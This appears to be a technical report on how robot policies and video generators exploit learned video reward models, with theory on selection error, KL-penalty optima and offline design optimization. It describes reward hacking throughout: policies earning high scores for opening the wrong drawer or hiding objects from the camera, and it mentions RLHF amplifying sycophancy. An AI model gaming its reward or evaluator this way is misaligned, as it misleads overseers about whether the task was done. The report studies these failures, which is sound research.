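# Optimizing against video-trained reward models: how learned scorers get exploited and what surrogate-design methods can do about it

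## What a video-trained reward model is, and why optimizing it is a design problem

A video-trained reward model is a neural network that scores videos. The score estimates how well a robot's attempt at a task, or a clip from a video generator, satisfies an instruction. Engineers build these models because people judge video slowly and a hand-written scoring rule covers only the task it was written for. They then train the robot's control program (its *policy*) or the video generator to raise the score.

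The score can be wrong in ordinary ways. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) instructed a simulated robot to open the middle drawer and scored its attempts with Robometer, a reward model for robots. In one attempt the robot opened the upper drawer, and Robometer scored it as highly as an attempt that opened the middle one. This is a *wrong-object failure*, in which the robot performs the right action on an object the instruction did not name. The error matters much more when a policy trains on the score than when someone uses it to sort a few recordings, because the policy gets as much reward for opening the upper drawer as for opening the middle one.

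Biologists who design proteins and engineers who design aircraft face a similar problem. They fit a model to past measurements and search for a design with a high predicted value, but sometimes the prediction is high because the model is wrong. A learned stand-in for a quantity that is impractical to measure is called a *surrogate*, and a reward model is one kind.

### What goes in and what comes out

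*Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era* (Liang, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 114 methods, treats a reward model as a function of a task specification and some evidence. The specification is usually a sentence, but it can be a picture of the goal or a demonstration. The evidence can be a single frame, the video so far, a pair of attempts, or a complete *execution*, meaning one whole attempt by a policy at a task, as recorded on video. In the drawer case, Robometer took eight frames and the instruction and returned a probability of success at the last frame.

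A score of 0.7 can mean different things in different reward models. It may be the probability that the task is done, the fraction of the task completed, or only an indication that this execution is better than one scored 0.6. Liang and Lin's survey therefore sorts models by what their output represents: whether the task is done, how far along it is, which of two executions is better, or what still lies ahead (such as the time left or the return the policy can expect). A fifth family combines several of these. Progress scores have become popular because, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning*, a signal at the end of the task cannot show whether the robot's present behaviour is advancing the task, leaving it unchanged or undoing earlier work.

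All these outputs are estimates of the *ground truth*, the quantity people want. For the drawer task, it is how far the middle drawer opened, which a simulator records exactly. For a real robot or a generated video, it is usually a person's judgment, and for a protein it is a laboratory measurement. Ground truth can be noisy, because instruments can make errors and human judgments, though closer to the intended task than any other label, can be subjective or inconsistent.

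### How the models learn to score

The easiest training signal to obtain is the order of frames in a successful demonstration, because it requires no annotation. If a demonstration has *T* frames, frame *t* gets the label *t*/*T*, so in an eight-frame clip the fourth frame counts as half done and the last as finished. This labeling relies on the assumption that progress increases with time. If the person steering the robot pauses halfway, the label keeps rising through the pause.

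Training on success and failure labels doesn't require that assumption. A person or a simulator labels how an execution ended, sometimes with a grade from 1 to 5, and the model learns to predict the label. According to Liang and Lin's survey, a model trained this way can reject only the kinds of failure covered by its negative examples, unless it has some other way to connect the instruction to the right object. But large robot datasets consist mostly of successes.

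A third signal is comparison between attempts. Judging that a successful attempt was better than a failed one is much easier than judging whether the failed one got 30% or 50% of the way. *Robometer* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on all three signals together, using more than a million recordings from 21 kinds of robot. The comparisons made it possible to use failed attempts that had no progress labels.

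Developers of video generators rely mainly on human preferences, which are comparisons too. The usual recipe is the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each video *x* a score *r*(*x*) and sets the probability that a person prefers video A to video B at

P(A preferred to B) = σ(*r*(A) − *r*(B)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Training adjusts *r* until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Video Generation with Human Feedback*, did this on a large scale. They ran 16,000 prompts through 12 generators to get 108,000 videos, and arranged these into 182,000 pairs. For each pair, professional annotators said which video was better, or declared a tie, on visual quality, on motion and on fit to the prompt. The same annotators also graded single videos from 1 to 5, so the team could compare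 the two kinds of label directly. Models trained on the pairs predicted preferences more accurately at every size of dataset. People can often see a difference between two videos to which they would give the same grade.

The formula contains only the difference between two scores, so adding a constant to every score changes nothing. A preference score therefore has no natural zero and is meaningful only for ranking videos like those the annotators compared. A video unlike those in the reward model's training data is *out of distribution*. Such videos can appear without any optimization, because generators improve. Liu and colleagues collected new data partly because reward models trained on short, low-resolution clips from older generators may miss fine detail and penalize glitches that newer generators rarely produce.

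### Filtering, choosing and training

How much a wrong score matters depends on how people use it. *No Free Checker* (Wan, Yue and colleagues, 2026) orders the uses by whether anything searches for ways to raise the score.

Filtering data puts the least optimization pressure on the reward model because the recordings exist before the model scores them, so nothing has shaped them to score well. A false positive does some harm by letting a failed demonstration into the training set, but such errors tend to average out over a large collection. Robometer used this kind of filtering to select the 100 best segments for each instruction from a two-armed robot's unlabelled recordings.

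Choosing among candidates means sampling several executions, actions or videos and keeping the one with the highest score. Wan and colleagues group this with filtering, since the candidates are still generated without access to the score. That grouping seems less apt for thousands of candidates than for a handful, because the highest-scoring candidate is more likely than a typical one to be one the model overrates, and this effect tends to grow with the number of candidates.

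Training puts the most pressure on a reward model. The policy produces a batch of executions, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The changed policy then produces the next batch. In the drawer study, each training run went through 40 such rounds of 126 executions, 5,040 in all. If some rare kind of execution scores too high, each round can make it more common, and Wan and colleagues conclude that one such region is enough to make a score unusable for training. The same holds for generators. Scoring errors pass directly into the trained generator, according to *GenRM-Flow* (2026), a paper on a new kind of video reward model.

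*Exploitation* is a rise in the score that comes from the reward model's errors, with no improvement in the results. *Over-optimization* means optimizing so far that the score keeps rising while the ground truth stalls or falls, or while some specific failure becomes more common. Training against a reward model can still be useful. Training with Robometer, for example, raised a real robot's success rate on one task from 20% to 85% within 45 minutes. But training demands more of a reward model than its other uses do. Liang and Lin's survey tested 27 evaluators and found the strongest good enough for filtering and selection, but none good enough to serve as a reward that a policy trains on moment by moment.

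The standard safeguard is a *KL penalty*. It is a cost that grows as the optimized policy departs from the *initial policy*, the one that existed before optimization. Writing π for the current policy, π₀ for the initial one and *r* for the score, training maximizes

average of *r* under π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀),

where the Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average, over executions drawn from π, of log(π/π₀), the logarithm of how much more probable the execution has become. Suppose the initial policy opens the upper drawer in one attempt out of eight, and after training it does so every time, in the same variety of ways as before. The divergence is log 8, or about 2.1. The change is then worth making, by this objective, if it raises the average score by more than 2.1β. A large β holds the policy close to where it started and a small one lets it roam.

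Video generators train under the same objective. *Video Generation Models* (2026), a survey of how developers tune generators after their initial training, describes the two main reinforcement-learning algorithms. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) limits how much a single update can change the probability of each step. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) samples several videos for one prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. Both include a KL term. PPO with a learned reward is still fairly uncommon for video, partly because the score usually applies to the whole clip, while the algorithm has to adjust the many small steps that produced it.

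### Optimizing a design from past measurements

*Offline model-based optimization* is the task of finding a better design using only a fixed set of past measurements, by fitting a surrogate to them and searching it. People work offline because measuring new designs can be expensive, as with proteins, or dangerous, as with aircraft (both examples are from Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues, 2021, *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*).

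The basic procedure has two steps, which Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Model-Based Optimization*, set out in their review of the field. The data are pairs (*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ), each a design and its measured value. First, fit a neural network *f* to the pairs by making the average of (*f*(*x*ᵢ) − *y*ᵢ)² as small as possible. Then start from some design and climb the surrogate by gradient ascent,

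*x*ₜ₊₁ = *x*ₜ + η∇*f*(*x*ₜ),

where the gradient ∇*f* points in the direction that raises the prediction fastest and η sets the length of the step. After a fixed number of steps, the current *x* is the proposed design.

Naively climbing the surrogate often fails because the search leaves the region the data cover and stops at designs for which the surrogate's predictions are far too high. Kim and colleagues call this "objective hacking" and equate it with reward hacking, the usual name for exploitation in reinforcement learning. Yet Kumar and Geng (2021) observe in *Designs from data* that a method is pointless if it can't beat the best design already in the dataset, and that beating it usually means moving away from the data at least somewhat. Improvement is possible when good parts are scattered across different designs in the data. If one past design has the best value of one component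 and another has the best value of a second, a surrogate that captures the two contributions separately can point to a combination nobody has tried.

### How the two problems match

| Designing from past data | Optimizing against a reward model |
|---|---|
| A design, such as a protein sequence | An execution, or a generated video |
| Past measurements | Labelled clips |
| The surrogate | The reward model |
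| A laboratory test | Simulator state, or human judgment |
| Gradient ascent or another search | Training the policy or generator |

Papers in the two columns use the word "oracle" in conflicting ways. *Autofocused oracles for model-based design* (Fannjiang and Listgarten, 2020) uses it for the surrogate. Luo and colleagues use it for the ground-truth reward in their robot experiments, and Kim and colleagues, writing about design, use it for the ground-truth evaluator. A rising "oracle score" can therefore reflect real improvement or exploitation of the surrogate. It is safer to call the learned scorer a "surrogate" or "reward model" and what it approximates the "ground truth".

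The match in the table is inexact in several ways, starting with the pairing of past measurements and labelled clips. A protein's measured fluorescence is a noisy measurement of the ground truth, whereas a frame-order label records only when a frame occurred. A reward model that fitted such labels perfectly would still predict elapsed time, which is a good proxy for progress only where the demonstration moved steadily toward its goal.

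A policy is also a distribution over executions, whereas a design is a single object. Fannjiang and Listgarten narrow this gap by searching for a probability distribution over designs, a "search model", that makes the expected result as good as possible. A typical algorithm draws designs from the distribution, gives more weight to those the surrogate scores higher, refits the distribution to the weighted sample, and repeats. Liu and colleagues tune a video generator with a similar method, reward-weighted regression, which gives high-scoring videos more weight in training. But a designer can pick one good protein from the final distribution and discard the rest, while a robot has to act from whatever situation it meets, so its whole distribution matters. That distribution can get better and worse at the same time. In the drawer study, the robot opened both the correct drawer and the wrong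 drawer more often.

The KL penalty has no exact counterpart in design. Designers worry about distance from the designs they have measured, because the surrogate is reliable near those designs, whereas the KL penalty measures distance from the initial policy. These two distances agree only if the reward model learned from executions like the initial policy's, and a general-purpose model such as Robometer learned from recordings that other people made for other purposes.

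Protein design and policy training also differ in how easily new data can be collected. Someone has to make and test a new protein to measure it, and offline methods assume that neither will happen. Kim and colleagues describe this setting as active learning (choosing which new points to measure) with zero rounds. A policy in training, by contrast, constantly produces new executions. These take very little effort to collect in simulation and require robot time on hardware, but in both cases they arrive without labels. Luo and colleagues estimate that a person could label the 120 to 512 executions of a single evaluation pass, whereas labelling all 5,040 from every training run is the work that a learned reward is meant to avoid. Someone optimizing against a reward model therefore has many unlabelled executions from the policy as it changes and can usually get a few of them labelled, but a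 strictly offline method uses neither the executions nor the labels.

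## Why a reward model that is accurate on average can still mislead an optimizer

Developers usually judge a reward model by how well it does on labelled clips held out of its training. Robometer does well by this kind of measure on the drawer task. Given a random success and a random failure from the initial policy's executions, it scores the success higher about 85% of the time. But Luo and colleagues found that the figure falls to 54%, barely above chance, when the robot failed by opening the wrong drawer. The overall figure stays high because five in six failures are of other kinds, in which the robot achieves little and gets a low score.

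A reward model's average accuracy over test clips weights each kind of execution by its share of the test set. Optimization raises the share of whatever scores well, including executions that the reward model overrates. These can be rare in the policy's current behavior, where they barely affect the average, and still become most of what the policy does after optimization.

A poor execution can get a high score for four reasons, and each needs a different remedy. The table gives an example of each on the drawer task. The misranking example comes from Luo and colleagues' experiments, and the others are hypothetical.

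| Error | Why the score is too high | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Selection error | Scores contain random errors, and picking the highest score favours upward ones | The top-scoring attempt of 100 equally good ones |
| Extrapolation error | The execution is unlike the training data | The arm ends in a posture that no training clip contains |
| Misranking | The execution is of a familiar kind, but the model orders it wrongly | Opening the upper drawer scores as high as opening the middle one |
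| Missing evidence | The video does not show what decides the outcome | The gripper hides how far the drawer has opened |

### Selection error

Suppose a reward model is unbiased, so its errors on any given execution average to zero. The highest-scoring clip will still, on average, have a score that is too high. The decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the *optimizer's curse* in 2006.

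Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let *v*ᵢ be the true value of candidate *i* and *s*ᵢ its score. Call the candidate with the highest score *w*, for winner, and the one that is truly best *b*. Then

*s*_w − *v*_w ≥ *s*_w − *v*_b ≥ *s*_b − *v*_b.

The first step holds because *b* has the highest true value, and the second because *w* has the highest score. The choice of *b* doesn't depend on the scores, so its error, on the right, averages zero. The winner's error, on the left, therefore averages zero or more.

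The size of the effect depends on the number of candidates. If all *n* are equally good and their errors are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, the top-scoring candidate's average error is σ times the expected maximum of *n* standard normal draws. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) approximates that expected maximum as (0.2069 ln(ln *n*) + 0.942)⁴, which is about 1.5 for 10 candidates, 2.5 for 100 and 3.2 for 1,000. If σ is 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, the top score among 100 equally good attempts is about 0.25 too high on average. The error grows slowly, reaching only about 4.9σ with a million candidates.

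The highest-scoring candidate's score is most inflated when all the candidates are equally good. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives the correct figures for three candidates whose true values are evenly spaced. With no gap between them, the winner's score is too high by 0.85σ on average. With a gap of σ, the excess is 0.54σ (the original paper printed 0.22σ), and the best candidate gets the highest score 73% of the time. With a gap of 3σ, the excess almost vanishes. Selection error therefore probably matters more late in training, when a policy's executions have become similar in quality and the differences between their scores are mostly error.

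Errors that the candidates share do less harm. In an example that Ben-Haim reproduces from the 2006 paper, two equally good candidates are each scored too high or too low by the same amount, with equal probability. The winner's score is too high three times in four if the errors are independent, but only half the time if they always agree, which removes the bias. Similarly, dim lighting that lowers every score in a scene does not affect the choice among attempts filmed there.

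Smith and Winkler propose treating each score as a noisy measurement and pulling it toward the value expected beforehand. If true values vary as much as the errors do, each score should move halfway to the average. This removes the bias, but Ben-Haim asks where the necessary probabilities should come from. When every candidate's score is equally noisy, the correction improves the estimate of how good the winner is but doesn't change which candidate wins, because pulling all scores in by the same proportion preserves their order.

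### Errors that depend on what the video shows

A neural network normally gives the same clip the same score every time, so rescoring the clip doesn't average away the error. Often the same visible feature raises the score whenever it appears, and a policy can learn to produce that feature. If the error instead varied haphazardly from clip to clip, the optimizer's curse would explain most of the problem.

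Extrapolation error occurs on inputs unlike the training data. A network returns a score for every input, even where no training examples constrain what that score should be. Selection error among candidates of equal quality grows slowly with their number, as the figures above show, but extrapolation error has no comparable limit. Its size depends on how far the search moves from the training data and how the network happens to behave there.

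A reward model can misrank ordinary executions. Luo and colleagues rewrote the drawer instruction to name the upper drawer, and Robometer still scored executions that opened the middle drawer above those that opened the upper one. Its scores reflected whether a drawer was opened, but not whether it was the drawer named in the instruction. A system that flags unusual videos would probably flag neither execution. For a general-purpose model, however, this kind of error is hard to distinguish from extrapolation, because nobody can say exactly which simulated drawers are familiar to a network trained on a million recordings of other scenes.

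A better network can't recover evidence that is missing from the video, because a reward model must give the same score to two executions that produce the same frames. In the drawer task, success requires an opening of at least 54 mm. If the gripper covers the gap in the last frame, a failed opening of 50 mm and a successful one of 54 mm may look identical.

Suppose a robot is learning to open a drawer, and its gripper hides the drawer in some clips. For those clips, the best a reward model can do is return the average result for executions that look the same. If 90% of them succeeded, a score of 0.9 is correct on average. During training, the policy might come to hide the drawer more often while opening it less, and the score would still be 0.9. A score that was well calibrated for the initial policy can therefore become wrong with no change in the reward model. More training clips from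 the same camera wouldn't fix this, but a second camera or a direct measurement of the drawer would.

### What optimizing under a KL penalty does

Training under a KL penalty has a known optimum, and from it one can work out which errors will grow. Write τ for an execution, π₀(τ) for its probability under the initial policy and *r*(τ) for its score. The policy that maximizes the average score minus β · KL(π ‖ π₀) is

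π(τ) = π₀(τ) exp(*r*(τ)/β) / *Z*,

where *Z* is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. In other words, π(τ) ∝ π₀(τ) exp(*r*(τ)/β).

*Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026), a paper on simulating reinforcement learning for agents, includes a proof. Call the distribution in the formula π\*. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives *r*(τ) = β log(π\*(τ)/π₀(τ)) + β log *Z*. Substituting this for the score turns the objective, for any policy π, into

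average of *r* under π − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) = β log *Z* − β · KL(π ‖ π\*).

The term β log *Z* does not depend on π. The divergence on the right is zero when π equals π\* and positive otherwise, so π\* is the only maximizer.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the formula as a Bayesian update, with the initial policy as the prior and the score as the evidence. The optimum reweights what the initial policy already does. If one execution scores 0.1 higher than another, its probability relative to the other is multiplied by exp(0.1/β), whether the difference is real or an error.

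The derivation assumes that the policy can produce any distribution over executions. A robot's policy can't fully do this, because it controls the arm but not where the objects start or how they slide. Training also adjusts one network for all situations, so a change meant for one situation affects others. Luo and colleagues therefore treat the formula as a first approximation when they retrain a whole policy, since such training also creates new behaviour.

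*Z* must also be finite, which a bounded score such as Robometer's success probability guarantees. For unbounded scores, *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes how the penalty can fail. If the error distribution has a heavy tail, meaning that extremely large errors are not rare enough, a policy can greatly raise its average score without improving true quality by very occasionally producing a wildly overrated output. It can do this while staying close to the initial policy. The paper presents this as only one possible result of training, but a likely one when developers cap the divergence at a fixed value. A preference score from the Bradley–Terry model is unbounded, so this failure is more of a concern for video generators than for a robot trained on a success probability.

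Now group the executions by outcome. If outcome *c* had probability *p*₀(*c*) at the start, the formula gives

*p*(*c*) = *p*₀(*c*) × (average of exp(*r*/β) within *c*) / (average of exp(*r*/β) over all executions),

with both averages taken under the initial policy. Under weak optimization β is large, *r*/β is small, and exp(*r*/β) is close to 1 + *r*/β. To that accuracy,

*p*(*c*) ≈ *p*₀(*c*) × (1 + (mean score of *c* − overall mean score)/β).

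An outcome therefore becomes more likely under weak optimization exactly when its mean score exceeds the overall mean. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, 2026) derived this condition to explain why language models trained on human preferences agree more often with a user's false beliefs, and Luo and colleagues applied it to robots. Experiments described later in this report support the condition.

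Robometer's scores on the drawer task show what the condition implies. Its mean score was 0.64 for the initial policy's successes, 0.61 for its wrong-object failures and 0.32 overall, which leaves about 0.18 for the remaining failures. Suppose, to keep the arithmetic simple, that every execution gets exactly the mean score of its outcome. The formula then predicts these shares:

| β | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failure |
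|---|---|---|---|
| Before optimization | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| 0.5 | 30% | 23% | 47% |
| 0.1 | 61% | 37% | 2% |
| 0.01 | 96% | 4% | 0% |

The share of wrong-drawer outcomes more than doubles, even though their mean score is slightly below that of successes. Both outcomes replace low-scoring failures, and the 0.03 difference between the two mean scores matters little until those failures are almost gone. Someone watching only the success rate would see steady improvement.

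The last row is the least realistic, because scores vary within each outcome and strong optimization depends on the highest of them. Shapira and colleagues note that a few very high scores can reverse the direction of change. Suppose that 99 in 100 executions of some failure score 0.1, the other one scores 1.0, and everything else the policy does scores 0.3. The failure's mean score is about 0.11, so weak optimization makes it rarer. Once β falls below about 0.16, the one overrated execution outweighs the other 99 and the failure becomes more common. A mean score computed before training therefore indicates the early direction of change but may be a poor guide later.

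The overall mean is also the right threshold only if the outcome can replace any other execution. In another of Luo and colleagues' tasks, the robot must stack one of two cubes, and the initial policy picks a cube by its position. Stacking the wrong cube therefore mainly replaces stacking the right one, so the relevant threshold is the mean score for correct stacks.

Shapira and colleagues show that choosing the best of *N* samples follows a similar rule, except that an execution's weight depends on its rank. If a fraction *u* of the initial policy's executions score no higher than a given execution, that execution's weight is proportional to *u*ᴺ⁻¹. A large *N* therefore favours whatever is overrepresented among the highest-scoring executions, much as a small β does.

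### Why low average error is not enough

Making a reward model more accurate helps, but a low average error does not guarantee that optimizing against it will produce a good policy. Luo and colleagues cite a 2025 result by Fluri and colleagues that low prediction error in a learned reward need not mean low *regret* after optimization, where regret is how far the optimized policy falls short of the best achievable one.

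A reward model with a low average error can still mislead an optimizer. Suppose it scores every execution correctly except for one worthless kind, which makes up 1 in 1,000 executions under the initial policy and which it scores as 1 instead of 0. Its average error under that policy is 0.001, but a policy that produces only the worthless kind gets the maximum score and achieves nothing. With coefficient β, the KL penalty for this change is β log 1,000, or about 6.9β, so whether it deters the policy depends on β and on how much the score can rise.

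In *The Limitations of Optimization from Samples*, Balkanski, Rubinstein and Singer (2015) proved that in some problems no algorithm can avoid such traps using the same data. Their main example is coverage, such as choosing *k* camera positions out of *n* so that together the cameras see as much of a building as possible. The data are random sets of positions, each with the total area it covers.

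For coverage problems, a number of random samples polynomial in *n* is enough to build a surrogate that is nearly exact on most new sets from the same distribution. If the coverage of any chosen set can be measured, adding the position that increases coverage most at each step achieves at least 63% of the best possible coverage. But with random samples alone, no algorithm can guarantee more than a 2^(−Ω(√log *n*)) fraction of the best coverage, and this fraction shrinks toward zero as *n* grows. This limit holds whatever distribution the samples come from and however long the algorithm runs.

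The proof uses one good group of positions hidden among many bad ones. In small samples, the good and bad groups contribute exactly the same amount. In large samples, a further set of "masking" positions already covers everything, so the good group again makes no visible difference. Its advantage appears only in sets with many of its members and few masking positions, which random sampling almost never produces. An algorithm can even learn how the positions divide into groups without learning which group is good. The surrogate is therefore accurate on nearly every set but uninformative about the sets where the good group has an advantage.

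*Rethinking Learnability in Offline Data-driven Optimization* (Qian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviews similar results that Balkanski and Singer later proved for other problems. The most striking concerns convex functions, which are bowl-shaped and normally among the easiest to minimize. For a certain class of convex functions with values between 0 and 1, an accurate surrogate can be learned from a reasonable number of samples, but no algorithm can use those samples to guarantee a result much closer than 1/2 to the minimum value.

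These theorems assume independent samples from a fixed distribution, exact values, and a goal of coming close to the best possible solution, and they concern the hardest function in a class. Video reward models differ on most of these points. Their clips come from whatever robots people happened to record, their labels may be frame positions or preferences, and nobody has shown that success at a manipulation task behaves like a coverage function. A developer may also be satisfied with a policy that clearly beats the initial one. So the theorems don't predict that any particular reward model will fail, but they do show that accuracy on held-out data doesn't guarantee that a model is safe to optimize, even for problems much simpler than scoring video.

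Some problems can be optimized from samples. When each component adds a fixed amount to the total and components enter the samples independently, Balkanski and colleagues estimate each component's contribution by comparing the average value of samples with and without it. *Optimization from Structured Samples for Coverage Functions* (2020) gets around the coverage result by recording which elements each sample covers as well as how many. By analogy, a video label could record which drawer moved and how far, instead of the usual grade alone, though the theorem doesn't extend to that case.

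### Accuracy along the optimizer's path

Balkanski and colleagues showed that for problems like coverage, a surrogate accurate to within a factor of 1 ± 1/*n*² on every possible input is good enough to optimize. That is far more accuracy than anyone can expect of a neural network. Qian and colleagues prove that in three settings, it is enough for the surrogate to be accurate only at the points the optimizer visits while climbing it.

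Two of the settings involve choosing a set of items with diminishing returns, meaning that each item adds less to a larger set than to a smaller one. One of the two results also covers functions that only approximately have this property. A greedy algorithm that picks 10 items is guaranteed 65% of the best value if the surrogate is exact. If the surrogate may be off by 1% in either direction at the points the algorithm visits, the formula for the guarantee gives 59%, and if it may be off by 10%, only 30%. Small errors accumulate because each choice builds on the earlier ones. The other result concerns local search, which adds or removes one item at a time.

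In the third setting, gradient descent minimizes a convex function, and the surrogate's slope has to be right where its value need not be. If the slope is off by at most ζ at every point visited, the result after *T* steps is within

(*G* + ζ)*D*/√*T* + ζ*D*

of the minimum, where *G* bounds the steepness of the true function and *D* is the width of the search region. Running longer shrinks the first term. The second term, ζ*D*, stays however long the search runs.

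Policy training meets none of these conditions as stated. It is neither greedy selection nor local search over sets, and the true success rate is not known to be convex in the weights of a policy network. The optimizer's path also depends on the surrogate, so in practice nobody can list the points to check until the optimizer has run, and correcting the surrogate would change the path. Qian and colleagues say that their theorems motivate practical methods but do not formally imply them.

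Still, the result suggests that a reward model for the drawer task needs to be right about the executions this policy produces as it trains, not about every conceivable video, so those executions are the ones to check. The first of them are available before training begins, and Robometer already failed on those that opened the wrong drawer.

### Correct order or correct values

Gradient descent needs correct slopes, but finding the single best design only requires a surrogate that ranks it first. Adding 10 to every prediction, or doubling it, leaves the top design at the top. Lyu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Learnability of Offline Model-Based Optimization*, therefore argue that designers should train surrogates to rank designs correctly instead of minimizing squared error. Minimizing squared error uses much of the network's capacity to fit the values of mediocre designs, which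 the search doesn't need.

Their analysis centres on the *ranking error*, the probability that the surrogate fails to score a near-optimal design above a clearly worse one. If the true values of two designs differ by at least γ, the surrogate can put them in the wrong order only if at least one prediction is off by γ/2 or more. The ranking error is therefore at most 4/γ² times the sum of the mean squared errors on the two groups of designs. With γ = 0.1 the multiplier is 400, so the bound is almost uninformative unless the predictions are extremely accurate. The bound for a surrogate trained directly on pairs of designs has no such multiplier.

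These results support ranking less strongly than they may seem to. Both are upper limits, and a looser limit on one method doesn't show that the method does worse. The two limits also aren't quite comparable, because the one for ranking includes a term for the mismatch between the training pairs and the pairs that matter, while the final one for squared error doesn't. Lyu and colleagues expect ranking to win when good and bad designs differ little in value, the surrogate orders its training pairs well and the mismatch is moderate.

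Their experiments support the argument more directly. They trained surrogates on only the worst 60% of points sampled from a standard test function with three peaks. The surrogate trained with squared error produced a flattened landscape that missed one of the high regions, while the one trained with their ranking method recovered all three peaks. The ranking method trains mostly on pairs containing one design from the top fifth of the data and one from the rest. On five design tasks, including robot bodies and DNA sequences, it had an average rank of 1.6 among seven methods, and an older ranking method came second with 2.6. Some margins were small, and the older method did better on the superconductor task.

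Ranking doesn't eliminate extrapolation error. The mismatch term, which Lyu and colleagues identify as the dominant source of error, grows with the distance between the near-optimal designs and the data. In their tests, the ranking error rose with this distance for every method.

For reward models, the argument applies best to choosing among candidates. Best-of-*N* selection uses only the order of the scores, and preference-trained models already learn from comparisons. Training under a KL penalty also depends on the scores' values, because they appear in the formula for its optimum. Suppose Robometer had given wrong-object failures a mean score of 0.20 instead of 0.61. They would still rank between successes at 0.64 and other failures at 0.18. But the overall mean would be about 0.26, above the mean for wrong-object failures, so weak optimization would make those failures rarer instead of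 more common.

*What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that even when a reward model ranks every output correctly, the ground-truth reward can improve arbitrarily slowly if the model's scores vary little across the initial policy's outputs. A less accurate model whose scores vary more can then produce better results for a while, but it is usually easier to exploit as training continues.

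## How robot policies and video generators have exploited visual rewards

Showing that an optimizer has exploited a reward model requires both the model's score and the ground truth for the same executions or videos. If both stay low, the optimizer hasn't exploited the reward model, and the score probably gave it too little guidance. Published cases differ in how fully they report both measurements, so some provide stronger evidence of exploitation than others.

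### Robots that learned from the score alone

In *SOLE-R1*, Schroeder, Weng and colleagues (2026) made both measurements on 40 manipulation tasks, in four simulators and on a real robot. At each time step, their reward model, SOLE-R1, generates a short text about what has changed in the video and what remains to be done, and then a number for progress. To compare it with other reward models, the team had robots learn every task from random movements, with no demonstrations and no reward except the reward model's score. This is a harsh test, and a KL penalty offers no protection because an initial policy that moves at random isn't worth staying close to.

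Robots trained on SOLE-R1's scores reached a success rate of at least 50% on 24 tasks. With scores from the strongest alternatives, GPT-5 and Gemini-3-Pro, they reached that rate on 7 and 5 tasks, respectively. Both are *vision-language models*, general-purpose models that take images and text and answer in text, and both date from 2025 and have since had successors. Robometer and the other specialized reward models produced almost no success outside one simulator, Meta-World. The real robot that Robometer did improve was already succeeding some of the time, so the model had some successes to reward.

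To see why runs failed, Schroeder and colleagues plotted *perceived success*, based on the highest progress the reward model predicted, against true success, based on the highest ground-truth reward the robot reached. For GPT-5 and Gemini, the typical failure was exploitation, with high perceived success and almost no true success. For SOLE-R1, both were usually low. The measure is biased toward finding exploitation because one overrated moment can raise the maximum, but that bias also applies to SOLE-R1 and probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

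The team also reviewed 100 executions by hand and assigned each failure a main cause. Three perceptual errors recurred in all the models: missing a brief event, misjudging a partly visible object, and giving credit for an appearance that usually accompanies success. In the general-purpose models, a fourth error was more common than any of these.

| Main cause of failure | SOLE-R1 | GPT-5 | Gemini-3-Pro |
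|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a brief event, such as first contact or a latch releasing | 34% | 14% | 17% |
| Object's state unclear in an incomplete view | 29% | 11% | 13% |
| Credited an appearance that usually accompanies success | 15% | 18% | 20% |
| Reported a success that the frames contradict | 9% | 42% | 38% |
| Other | 13% | 15% | 12% |

Missed events and unclear views are both cases of missing evidence. A button may go down between the moments when the model scores the video, or the gripper may block the wrist camera's view of a part that is not quite inserted. SOLE-R1 tends to return a low score when the view is unclear. This makes it harder to exploit, but the robot gets no reward for the near misses that lead up to a success. In many of the runs that failed this way, the robot hovered near an object or tapped a handle repeatedly while the predicted progress stayed low.

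A reward model that credits appearances misranks behavior, because it gives a gripper beside a handle credit that only pulling the handle should receive. SOLE-R1's errors of this kind usually produce no more than a moderate score, but even that can hold a policy back. Training rewarded predicted progress at every time step, so a policy can keep receiving the reward by leaving the gripper beside the handle.

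False successes did the most damage. The general-purpose models scored a blocked view as a lifted object, or closeness as a grasp. Like the imaginary robot that learned to hide the drawer, policies learned to arrange the camera and the objects so that the model gave success a confident score. A camera on the robot's wrist moves with the arm, so the policy has some control over the reward model's input.

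Crediting appearances and reporting false successes together account for 60% of GPT-5's failures, 58% of Gemini's and 24% of SOLE-R1's. These shares are rough, since SOLE-R1's developers assigned the causes themselves. The failed attempts in SOLE-R1's training data, which a later section describes, seem to explain much of its resistance.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (Gumbsch, Barcellona and colleagues, 2026) tracked reward and task success during training on a simulated nut-assembly task. A vision-language model judged from the video whether the robot had finished. Across five runs, the policy's reward rose, but the policy never completed the task. Such judges often report success too early, for example when the robot has only picked up the object. A policy that gets the full reward at that point gains nothing by finishing. This is again misranking, and it occurs at an ordinary stage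 of the task that every successful attempt passes through.

To address this, Gumbsch and colleagues improve the judge's instruction before the policy starts to learn. A second model proposes new wordings, and the procedure keeps those that improve the judge's performance on clips cut from a few demonstrations. Avoiding false successes counts 100 times as much as recognizing real ones. This weighting can lead the search to a wording that makes the judge reject everything, which prevents exploitation but gives the policy nothing to learn from. The search rarely recovers once it finds such a wording, so they run it several times and keep the best result.

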